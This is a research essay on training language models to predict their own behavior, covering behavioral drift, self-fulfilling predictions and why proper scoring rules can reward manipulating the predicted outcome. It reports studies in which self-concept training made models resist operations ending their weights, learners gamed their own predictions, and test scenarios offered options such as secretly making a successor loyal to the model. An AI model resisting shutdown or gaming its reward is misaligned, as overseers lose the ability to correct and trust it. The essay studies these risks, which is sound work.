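# Side effects of training language models to predict their own behavior

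## How a language model is trained to predict its own behavior

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Developers can adjust these weights further by training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, which is called finetuning. In self-prediction training, the examples are questions about the model itself, such as how it would answer a given prompt or how many of a hundred requests of a certain kind it would refuse. The correct answers come from measurements of the model's own behavior. Researchers hope this will produce models that describe their own behavior accurately. But the same weights produce both the descriptions and the behavior, so training a model to predict its behavior may also change that behavior.

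A *self-prediction* is a model's answer to a question about how it would behave on a given input or kind of input. *Object-level behavior* is what the model does when it actually receives such an input, in a separate conversation that does not contain the prediction.

### Why train a model to predict itself

A developer can ask a model about its goals but cannot check the reply, because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes asking a model about its general objectives from asking how it would behave in fairly specific hypothetical cases. The paper allows that a model might predict its behavior in specific cases and still be unable to state its objectives. A developer can check a prediction about a specific case by running the model on that case and comparing the prediction with what the model does.

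Someone who can run the model on a case has little need for its prediction, and Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical application. The hope is that the skill will carry over from cases that are easy to check to cases that are not. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) lists hard cases such as long tasks, tasks with tools and tasks with several parties, which are all expensive to construct and difficult to measure faithfully.

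Without special training, language models are poor at predicting their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar measured twelve models on nine behavioral evaluations and asked each model to predict its own rates from a description of the situation. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, and it varies with the academic subject of the question. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, a number r between −1 and +1 that is +1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a model that put every rate twenty points too low would still score +1. The average for direct self-report was +0.04. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about AI agents in general, the answers tracked each model's own behavior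 somewhat better, at +0.16. Finetuning is an obvious next step.

### The recipe

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues published the training method that most later work follows, and they presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Their poster illustrates the method with a question about whether to charge customers for software updates. Option A is "Let's do it!" and option B is "This is unnecessary".

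The experimenters first give the model this question alone and record its response at a *sampling temperature* of 0. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the temperature controls how the program picks among them. At a temperature of 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely piece. Suppose the model picks A.

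Next they extract a property from the response, in this case whether the model chose the more wealth-seeking option. For A the value is yes. For other prompts, the property might be the response's second character, its first word, or whether a number is odd or even. Binder and colleagues ask for a property because a model could answer "what would your output be?" by ignoring the hypothetical and responding to the prompt. Reporting a property requires one more step of computation.

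Binder and colleagues then ask the model, in a fresh context, whether it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option if someone had asked it the business question, which they quote in full. The model must answer immediately, without a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer). Otherwise, it could write down its response to the business question and then check whether that response was the more wealth-seeking option.

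Finally, they finetune the model with the hypothetical question as input and the recorded "yes" as the correct output. Let x be the prompt, q(x) the hypothetical question about it, M₀ the model before training, and f the rule that extracts the property from the model's reply. The label is y = f(M₀(x)), and finetuning adjusts the weights to lower −log p(y | q(x)), which makes the recorded answer more probable. The business question on its own, with the reply A, never appears among the training examples, and the poster marks it "not seen in training". Since no example trains the model to change its answer to the business question, it is a side effect if that answer does change.

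Binder and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a *low-rank adapter*. This method freezes the original weights and trains only two narrow matrices, whose product is added to a weight matrix. The rank is the width of the narrow matrices, which was 32. For a matrix of 8,192 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 has about half a million numbers, against 67 million in the original. The adapter is small, but unless someone switches it off, the model applies it to every input, including both ordinary questions and questions about how the model would answer them. The researchers finetuned OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service, and the company does not disclose its method.

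The training set held about 30,000 examples, which each model saw once. They came from six datasets, including sentence completions from Wikipedia, sequences of countries, and questions that offer a wealth-seeking or a power-seeking option. Six other datasets were used only for testing. The models predicted the same properties of their answers in training and testing, so a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions was tested on the second character of the next animal in a list. As a baseline, Binder and colleagues used the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer for that type of question. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time, so the model's self-predictions must be right more often than that to beat the baseline.

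The average accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose on the held-out datasets from 32.6% before training to 49.4% after. Some of that rise may have little to do with self-knowledge. Models that had not been finetuned refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong prediction, so learning to answer at all would raise the score. The models also could not predict some properties, mostly those that depend on a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story, the length of a text, or whether a film review would be favorable.

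The trained models' predictions also reflected how likely alternative responses were, even though the labels recorded only the most likely one. This result is harder to explain as learned compliance. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated prediction of the answer's second character would be "a" 70% of the time. On sequences of animals, Llama's average deviation from perfect calibration fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training, while the deviation for a different model trained to predict Llama was still 21.3. For Llama, the effect was weaker on other properties.

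*Entropy* is the usual measure of how varied a model's outputs are. If the possible outputs have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. The model in the animal example has an entropy of about 1.3 bits. A model that always outputs "cat" has an entropy of zero, and one that outputs three animals with equal probability has an entropy of about 1.6 bits. A model with low entropy is easy to predict, both for itself and for others, so Binder and colleagues adjusted for entropy in one of their checks.

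### The comparison with a second model

A model that predicts its own responses well may only have learned from 30,000 examples what such responses look like. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's responses. If the examples are enough to predict those responses, the second model should predict them about as well as the first model does, or better if it is more capable.

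Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama 70B, reached only 31.8%. A reverse test, meant to rule out some peculiarity of GPT-4o, showed the same pattern. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama 70B predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap. In a separate run with growing training sets, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama 70B levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

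Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of *introspection*. By their definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. They suggest self-simulation as a possible mechanism. For example, to predict the second letter of the next word it would write in a sentence about the summits of a mountain, the model would internally arrive at "Fuji" and then take the "u".

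The result has exceptions. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%.

Readers have also disputed the interpretation. Commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Binder and colleagues' online summary, one reader objected that a hypothetical question is nearly a rephrasing of the original. The researchers replied that the hypothetical questions can't be mere rephrasings, because models do badly on them without finetuning. A later comment offered an explanation that is consistent with this but doesn't involve introspection. Finetuning might teach a model to read "what would be the third letter of your response?" as "what is the third letter of the next country in this list?". The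 model would then do a two-step lookup without referring to itself, and would naturally match its own earlier answer more often than another model would. The researchers' side responded that if a model consistently predicts its own answers where they differ from those of other models, this suggests at least a minimal form of introspection, however simple the method.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned abstractions. He does not think the results demonstrate that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

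Models do not have an advantage in predicting their own behavior in every setting. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to estimate how likely a change to a prompt was to change their answer. In one pair, Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although another pair showed an own-model advantage. On such tasks, a model's general ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

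Which of these accounts is right matters less for studying side effects, because in both self-simulation and the two-step lookup, the model makes its prediction using the same parts that produce the response, and finetuning on predictions changes those parts.

### One prompt or many, fixed labels or rewards

The recipe so far covers *single-prompt prediction*, in which the model predicts a property of its response to one given prompt. In *rate prediction*, the model predicts how often it behaves a certain way across a family of situations, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. Blandfort and Pawar built a training set for rate prediction. Each question shows the model several example items of one kind, followed by "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The label is the measured number, such as 83.

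A model can get better at predicting its response to a single prompt without getting much better at reporting how often it behaves a certain way. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's recipe on Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the same finetuned model's reports of its rates on other evaluations hardly improved, from an average correlation of +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest, as an interpretation, that a property of the next response is already present in the model's internal activity while it reads the prompt, so finetuning only needs to connect it to the answer. A rate across many situations isn't present in a single pass through the model, so finetuning can only teach it as a fact to remember. If so, a model's accuracy at predicting the second character of its response is poor evidence that it can say how often it would lie.

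Methods also differ in how the training uses the answer key. Binder and colleagues, like Blandfort and Pawar, use supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to reproduce fixed answers in the training data. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answer, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to give answers with higher rewards. Zeng and colleagues use this to reward agreement between self-report and measured behavior, with much the same scores as in their tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, predicted with probability 0.92 that its code for a small programming task would call one of the built-in functions on a list. One of five sampled programs did, a rate of 0.20, so the prediction scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a looser kind of agreement, in which an explanation is scored by how well an outside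 simulator can use it to predict the model's sampled behavior.

Training that rewards a model for predictions that match its behavior can still use a fixed record of that behavior. Zeng and colleagues computed the labels once, from the model before training, for all but one of their task types. A model gains nothing by changing its behavior when the labels are fixed. If the experimenters instead keep measuring behavior during training and reward agreement with the latest measurement, the model can get more reward by predicting better or by behaving as it predicted.

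### One set of weights

Even with fixed labels, training a model to predict its own behavior can change that behavior, because, as Blandfort and Pawar write, "self-knowledge and the policy share weights" (the policy is the model's way of acting). Binder and colleagues found that Llama behaved slightly differently after self-prediction training. They therefore trained the second model on the behavior of the finetuned Llama, which both models would have to predict in the test.

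M₁ is the model after training. Its predictions can be graded against f(M₀(x)), the recorded behavior used as labels, or against f(M₁(x)), the *re-elicited behavior*, which is obtained by running the trained model on the same prompts again. Any difference between the two behaviors that the training caused is *behavioral drift*. Suppose the model in the business example has learned to answer "yes, I would have chosen the wealth-seeking option" but, after the same training, picks B when it gets the question directly. Its prediction is correct when graded against the recorded behavior and wrong when graded against the re-elicited behavior. The opposite can happen if the model predicts "no" when the recorded answer is "yes", and then picks B. A high score against re-elicited behavior shows that the model's predictions match its current behavior, but not whether training moved the predictions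 toward the behavior or the behavior toward the predictions.

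## Four reasons a model's predictions may match its behavior after training

An experimenter needs four measurements to tell whether training changed the model's predictions, its behavior, or both. In rate prediction, all four are percentages. Before training, the model predicts a rate p₀, and its actual rate b₀ is the share of its recorded replies that have the property in question. This recorded rate is also the training label. After training, the model predicts p₁, and running it again on the same inputs gives the re-elicited rate b₁. The predictions are perfect when p₁ = b₁.

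In an invented example, users ask a model whether their business plans are sound. The model says yes to 60% of the plans but predicts it would say yes to 80%. So p₀ is 80, while b₀ and the label are 60.

Developers hope for *learning*, in which the model's prediction changes to match the label and its behavior stays the same. The model ends up predicting a 60% approval rate and approving 60%.

But finetuning may also make the model more agreeable for a reason unrelated to its predictions. Perhaps the short answers in the training data have made it less likely to raise objections, and it now approves 75% of the plans. If it also predicts a 75% approval rate, this is *tracking*, meaning that the behavior changed for another reason and the prediction then changed to match it.

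In *self-fulfilling consistency*, the behavior moves toward the prediction. The model keeps predicting 80% and starts approving 80% of the plans. A fixed label of 60 pushes the prediction down, which works against this outcome. Self-fulfilling consistency is a more natural result of training that rewards the model whenever its predictions match its latest behavior.

Finally, the model might approve every plan and predict that it will. An outsider who always guesses "yes" would then be right every time without knowing anything about the model. In this case, called *increased predictability*, predictions match behavior more often because the behavior has become more uniform or more typical of models in general.

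| Route | Prediction (p₀ → p₁) | Behavior (b₀ → b₁) | Gap between p₁ and b₁ | Gap between p₁ and the old label | How often an outsider who always says yes is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 80 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 0 | 0 | 60% → 60% |
| Tracking | 80 → 75 | 60 → 75 | 0 | 15 | 60% → 75% |
| Self-fulfilling consistency | 80 → 80 | 60 → 80 | 0 | 20 | 60% → 80% |
| Increased predictability | 80 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 0 | 40 | 60% → 100% |

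All four models predict their current behavior perfectly, although one of them now approves every bad plan it sees. *Position* (2026) proposes training models so that the traits they declare describe how they act, but a standard like this does not distinguish between the four. Real training runs can also combine the routes, with the prediction and the behavior each moving part of the way toward the other.

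### Comparisons that separate the routes

Comparing b₁ with b₀ distinguishes learning from the other reasons, since only learning leaves the behavior unchanged. But small changes are hard to detect. If the true rate is 60%, a rate measured on a hundred randomly drawn plans has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 5-point change could easily go unnoticed. The overall rate can also stay at 60% while the model approves different plans than before. It is better to give both versions of the model the same plans and compare their replies one by one.

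Another check is to grade p₁ twice, against the old label and against the re-elicited behavior. If the behavior has drifted to 75% and the model also predicts 75%, memorizing the label can't explain the match, because the label was 60%. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, graded models both ways, and in some set-ups the predictions fit the new behavior better than they fit the labels. In the example, though, every route except learning produces this result, so grading twice rules out memorization but doesn't show why the behavior changed.

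An outside predictor that never consults the model helps to detect increased predictability. Blandfort and Pawar, for example, use the average behavior of other models. If the outside predictor's predictions improve, that isn't proof on its own. In the example, the outside predictor that always predicts yes also does better under tracking and self-fulfilling consistency, because the model says yes more often.

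The model's error falls by 20 points in all four cases, from 20 to 0. If the outsider predicts a rate of 100%, its error falls by 0 points under learning, 15 under tracking, 20 under self-fulfilling consistency and 40 under increased predictability. Blandfort and Pawar subtract the outsider's gain from the model's gain and credit only the remainder to self-knowledge. This leaves 20 points for learning, 5 for tracking and none for the other two. The result depends on the choice of outsider, since one that always predicted 60% would become less accurate as the behavior drifted.

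None of these comparisons shows whether the self-prediction questions caused the drift. To test this, the experimenter can finetune a second copy of the model on the same amount of data with no self-prediction content. For example, the copy might read the same business plans and give the number that concern restaurants. If its approval rate also rises to 75%, finetuning of that size and format is enough to explain the drift. If the rate stays at 60%, something about the self-prediction questions changed the model's behavior, though not necessarily the predictions themselves. Questions about approving plans might make a model more approving regardless of the numbers it learns to give as answers.

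### The model that answers and the model that behaves

An appendix to Blandfort and Pawar's paper describes the assumptions behind a self-prediction experiment. It diagrams the experiment as two causal branches that meet in one hidden variable, the model's disposition D, which in the example is its tendency to approve business plans.

One branch leads to the prediction. A researcher who wants to know the approval rate writes a question about it (link L1). The model interprets the question (L2), uses that interpretation to get information about its disposition (L3) and gives an answer (L4), which the researcher converts into a numerical prediction (L5). On the other branch, the same disposition, the test situation and chance together produce the behavior (L6), which the test software scores (L7).

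The two branches share only D. Blandfort and Pawar argue that if the prediction is wrong, the error must have entered at one of these links or through an assumption that connects the branches. These assumptions, which they label L0, are that a common disposition exists, that the same model configuration both answers and behaves, and that asking the model does not influence its behavior. They concede that there may be other assumptions nobody has stated.

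The condition that asking must not influence behaving is easy to satisfy for a model with fixed weights, because a question in one conversation doesn't change the weights and so cannot affect the reply in a separate conversation. Blandfort and Pawar call such an influence speculative, but they note a similar effect in people, known in survey research as the mere-measurement effect, in which asking people about their behavior changes it.

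Self-prediction training may violate the last two assumptions. The labels describe the behavior of M₀, the model before training, but the predictions come from M₁, the model after training. Measuring behavior again on M₁ fixes this mismatch, because the predictions and the behavior then come from the same weights. But it doesn't rule out that training on the questions changed the behavior. If learning to predict an 80% approval rate made the model approve 80% of plans, M₁ has the disposition it reports, but only because it was trained on the questions.

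### Why the final numbers can be the same

Suppose a training run in the business example ends with a prediction of 75% and an approval rate of 75%. This could be tracking, where finetuning made the model more agreeable and the prediction changed to match. Or training on the label of 60% could have lowered the prediction from 80% while the prediction raised the approval rate from 60%. In both cases, the prediction starts at 80%, the approval rate starts at 60%, and both end at 75%. Any comparison that uses only these four numbers, including the one with an outside predictor, will therefore give the same result in both cases.

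Guo and colleagues provide some further evidence by recording predictions and behavior at every training batch. In a run that left the behavior free to change, it changed mostly within the first 1,000 steps. After that, the gap widened between how well the predictions fit the old labels and how well they fit the current behavior. But this order of events doesn't establish the cause, since one change to the shared weights could affect the behavior early and the predictions later.

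Accurate labels also make it hard to detect self-fulfilling predictions, where the behavior shifts to match the prediction. A label of 60 trains the model to predict the 60% rate it already has. Even if its behavior fully followed its prediction, the rate would stay at 60%, and the model would appear to have only learned to predict itself.

Deliberately wrong labels remove this difficulty. The experimenter could train one copy of the model on a label of 90 and another on a label of 30, keeping everything else the same. Drift from finetuning in general should affect both copies alike. If both then approve about 75% of plans, the labels did not affect the behavior. If the copy trained on 90 approves 85% and the copy trained on 30 approves 45%, the labels shifted the behavior toward them, even though no training example showed the model approving or rejecting anything.

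### Evidence from training on false descriptions

Results from other kinds of training suggest that a model's behavior can follow its self-description. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on statements about what they are, such as their weights or the particular running instance. The training data contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Yet models trained to identify with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject an operation that would end those weights. The increase was 52 points for models trained to identify with the running instance and only 8 for those trained to identify with a goal.

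The design resembles the test with two copies, because the trained versions differ in the self-description they received. The content of the description seems to have mattered, since training did not simply make the models resist every change. In 14 of 20 comparisons involving things that a model had not learned to identify with, resistance was lower than before training. However, these descriptions were statements about what a model is, and the experiments do not establish that behavior would also follow a number for how often a model says yes.

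Results from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) are more mixed. During training, the model played an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. It still chose the trained belief more often than chance when given a standard assistant prompt instead. The experimenters then compared models trained on a negative belief with models trained on its positive counterpart, using tasks unrelated to the training. Some behavior changed, but conformity did not. Confidence and giving up on hard problems depended only on whether the belief was negative or positive.

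*The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) tested persona injection, which gives a model a character to adopt. This changed the models' reports about themselves in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on their behavior. A model's predictions about itself could still be self-fulfilling, but this result is a reason not to assume so.

Guo and colleagues come closest to directly testing false self-prediction labels. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A". They then asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. They call the replies explanations, but each is also a prediction about a single prompt, which they could check by deleting the hint and running the model again.

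One experiment replaced Qwen's labels with labels describing another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The two models' labels agreed on 53% of the examples, so when all the labels came from Llama, 47% were false for Qwen. The false labels all described what Llama would do, so if behavior follows predictions, Qwen should have begun to answer like Llama.

Training on Llama's labels did not make Qwen behave more like Llama. Two models' behavior counted as matching on a question if they gave the same answers both with the hint and without it. The trained Qwen matched the original Qwen about 80% of the time and Llama about 55% of the time, whether its labels came from Qwen, from Llama or from a mixture. The false labels did harm its predictions, which fit its own current behavior 88% of the time after training on Qwen's labels and 69% after training on Llama's. Even with Llama's labels, the predictions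 fit Qwen's current behavior better than Llama's. In this experiment, the model's behavior influenced its predictions more than the false labels influenced its behavior.

This result is limited evidence because, while the model learned from the labels, a second term in the training objective penalized it for departing from the original Qwen's answers to the multiple-choice questions. The penalty may have suppressed a self-fulfilling effect. The model's answers still changed on about 20% of the questions, but they did not shift toward Llama's.

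In another experiment, Guo and colleagues made new labels from the model's current behavior at every training step and replaced a chosen share of them with random wrong answers. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the model's predictions fit its current behavior better than its original behavior. At 60% or below, the fit to both dropped sharply. Despite the same kind of penalty, the model's behavior matched the original only about half the time, so it was able to change considerably. Yet it matched the original about equally often whatever the share of false labels.

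That result is some evidence against a self-fulfilling pull, but random errors would not push the behavior in any consistent direction. Nobody seems to have published a stronger test, which would use labels that are wrong in a consistent direction and no penalty to keep the behavior from changing.

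## When training rewards a model for acting as it predicted

Whether training pushes a model's behavior toward its predictions depends on what the training measures. In the business example with a fixed label of 60%, the loss (the error that finetuning reduces) falls as the model's prediction approaches 60%. The loss is the same whether the model is by then approving 60% of the plans or 90%, so training doesn't reward the model for changing how many it approves.

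The behavior can still drift because the weights are shared, and Blandfort and Pawar measured such drift. But neither the loss nor reinforcement learning against a fixed answer key favors drift in any particular direction.

### When the labels follow the behavior

A developer who finds that training has changed the behavior might measure it again, write new labels and train again. Each round is ordinary supervised finetuning on labels that were true when the developer wrote them, but repeated rounds can still change the behavior a lot.

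Suppose the model's approval rate changes by half as much as its prediction, so lowering the prediction by 10 points lowers the approval rate by 5. The model starts out predicting 80% and approving 60%. The first round of training teaches it to predict 60%, and this 20-point drop lowers its approval rate to 50%. The developer then measures 50% and trains the model to predict that, which lowers the rate to 45%. The next round lowers it to 42.5%. Prediction and behavior both approach 40%, where further training changes nothing. The model then predicts its approval rate accurately, but it approves a third fewer plans than it did at the start, even though no step rewarded it for approving fewer.

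The half-speed figure is invented. If changing the prediction did not change behavior, the process would end after one round at 60%. If behavior changed by more than the prediction did, each correction would cause a larger change in behavior than the last, and the approval rate would fall to zero.

Economists and computer scientists call a prediction *performative* when making it affects the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect with a function f, where f(p) is the probability of an event after someone has predicted it with probability p. A prediction with f(p) = p is a *fixed point*, and it is accurate even though it influenced the outcome. In the paper's example, a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw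 their money. The f in this example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper repeatedly updated its forecast to the probability that the previous one produced, the forecast would end near 10% if it started below 60%, and near 90% if it started above.

Oesterheld and colleagues regard this kind of repeated correction as comparatively safe. It leads to accurate predictions, and nothing in it selects the fixed point with the best score, so the one it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point. In a language model, predictions would influence behavior through shared weights instead of through readers, and the strength of that influence has to be measured. In the experiments with false labels, behavior showed no sign of moving toward the labels, though in the clearest of these experiments a penalty held the behavior in place.

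### A reward for agreement

The incentive changes when the model's current behavior counts toward its reward. Take a single business plan. The model approves it with probability q. In a separate conversation, it predicts with probability r that it would approve. The trainer samples one reply and one prediction independently and pays a reward of 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. They agree when both are yes or both are no, so the expected reward is

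qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

The slope of this expression in q is 2r − 1, so the reward rises as approval becomes more likely whenever the model predicts approval with probability above one half.

At q = r = 0.6, the model predicts approval exactly as often as it approves, yet the expected reward is only 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 from a coin toss. With r held at 0.6, raising q to 0.7 increases the reward to 0.54, and raising q to 1 increases it to 0.6. The slope in r is 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above 0.5, so the reward also rises if the model predicts approval more often. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always approves the plan and always predicts that it will. Always refusing and predicting refusal earns the same reward, but for a model that starts at q = r = 0.6, the reward increases toward approval.

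A wrong prediction can even reverse the behavior. Suppose the model approves a plan 30% of the time but predicts approval 80% of the time. The slope of the expected reward is 0.6 in the approval rate q and −0.4 in the prediction r, so training pushes the approval rate up and the prediction down. If training can change both equally easily, the approval rate passes one half before the prediction falls below it, and then both rise to 1. The model ends up always approving a plan that it used to reject 70% of the time.

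These derivations assume that the trainer applies the reward to the behavior as well as the prediction. In reinforcement learning, the trainer chooses which sampled outputs to make more or less likely. If the trainer applies the reward only to the prediction, the slope in q still describes how the reward would respond to a change in behavior, but no update follows that slope. The behavior can then change only as a by-product of updates to the weights it shares with the prediction, as it does under fixed labels.

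The effect also depends on whether the model is given the particular plan when it makes its prediction. If it is, the reward favors a predictable reply to each plan, and the model can achieve this by always approving some plans and always rejecting others, while its overall approval rate stays at 60%. In rate prediction, the model is given only the kind of plan. Any difference between its replies to plans of that kind then lowers agreement with the prediction, so the reward favors giving them all the same reply.

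### Why a proper scoring rule does not help

An obvious objection is that agreement is a crude reward, since it pays a model that approves 60% of the time for predicting 100%. Statisticians avoid this with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. A common one is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the model now states its probability r outright and approves with probability q, its expected loss is

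(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the prediction is from the true rate, and is zero when the model is perfectly calibrated. The second term depends only on the behavior. A calibrated model that approves a plan 70% of the time still has a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which it can reduce only by behaving more consistently. If it approves the plan 90% of the time and predicts that rate, the loss is 0.09, and at 100% it is zero.

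A model can even lower its loss by becoming less accurate about itself. If it keeps predicting 70% but approves the plan 80% of the time, the first term rises to 0.01 while the second falls to 0.16, for a total of 0.17. The formula expands to r² + q(1 − 2r), which falls as q rises whenever r is above one half. This is the same condition as for the agreement reward, and it also applies to the logarithmic score, another proper rule.

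Scoring predictions against an average of several replies weakens the incentive to act more uniformly. If the trainer samples n replies and compares the prediction with the share that approve, the second term becomes q(1 − q)/n. For an approval rate of 70%, this is 0.042 with five samples and 0.0021 with a hundred, so with a hundred the model gains almost nothing by acting more uniformly. But the first term remains. A model that predicts 80% and approves 60% of the time loses about 0.04, and it can remove nearly all of this by lowering its prediction to 60% or raising its approval rate to 80%. As the number of samples grows, the reward therefore shifts from favoring increased predictability to favoring self-fulfilling consistency.

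Proper scoring rules fail here because their designers assumed that the forecaster could not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy and notes that most later work also relies on it. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that when forecasters can affect the event, strictly proper rules do not deter them from manipulating the outcome.

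Oesterheld and colleagues proved the stronger result that, under fairly mild conditions on f, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% that earns the best expected score is almost never accurate. In the half-speed example, repeated relabelling brought the model to a prediction and an approval rate of 40%, where the expected Brier loss on a single plan is 0.24. If the model instead predicts 0%, its approval rate falls to 20% and its expected loss to 0.20, the lowest it can get. A training process that searched for the best score would therefore produce a model that underestimates its approval rate by 20 percentage points.

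In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. For yes-or-no events, they could design scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but these rules are impractical because their stakes vary enormously from one probability to another. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes. If there are several fixed points (forecasts that match the probabilities they lead to), even an accurate forecaster would have an incentive to bring about the one with the most extreme probabilities.

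In some existing training, the reward for accurate prediction also affects the answer being predicted. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to answer questions and state their confidence, with a reward for correctness and a Brier penalty on the confidence. A model that is right with probability p, and says so, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it always does better by being right more often. The paper warns against simply substituting the logarithmic penalty, which "does not incentivize correctness". Under that penalty, if a model can be right at most half the time on a question, trying its best and stating 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would earn more, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

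### Whether training follows the incentive

Training may not teach a model a behavior even when the reward favors it. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly assume a capable forecaster who knows how its forecasts affect the world and aims for the best score. We can't assume all of this about a finetuned language model.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's score, and *revealed* if the learner would adopt the behavior given enough capacity and training. Otherwise the incentive is *hidden*. The paper's motivating example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by learning to predict its users better, or by changing who its users are and what they like until they are easy to predict.

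Krueger and colleagues built a very small test of this. A program predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The program can thus predict badly now to make its task easier later. Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction. The performance measure was the same as before, but selection between copies could favor those whose past predictions had made their present task easy.

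The same behavior sometimes appeared without an outer loop. In a second test, a program played a repeated game against its own previous move, and its training counted only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, one standard learning method still settled on the move that increases later reward, because its current move was correlated with its last.

When developers choose between models trained to predict themselves, their choice can reward changes in behavior even if the training does not. Suppose a team trains twenty copies on fixed labels, measures each copy's behavior again and keeps the one whose predictions fit best. A copy that happens to have drifted toward approving everything is easy to predict, so it has a good chance of being chosen. Nobody in these sources ran that experiment with language models, and a team that selects among only a few similar copies would probably see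 a small effect.

### Training on statements about AI

Behavior can also come to match a description without any reward for matching. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act like the AI systems described in their training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word). Some versions also received millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, such as news articles, research papers and fiction. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing either the safe action or the harmful one. For another version, the researchers added no synthetic documents and filtered out most of the ordinary text about AI.

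The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In each, one option was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the model's own values. The documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results below but not those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
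| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training as chat assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. So the evidence that descriptions shape behavior is strong for good conduct and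 weak for bad conduct, at least when models are tested by having them choose between two written options.

These documents differ from self-prediction labels in ways that make the labels look safer. The documents describe AI systems in general and show which action a system takes and why, which comes close to demonstrating the behavior, while a label such as "60" doesn't demonstrate any behavior. They also total about five billion tokens in the main stage of training, while Binder and colleagues used some 30,000 short examples. Most importantly, the documents describe conduct that differs from what the model would otherwise do, so a model that imitates them must change, while a model that imitates a true label keeps doing what it already does.

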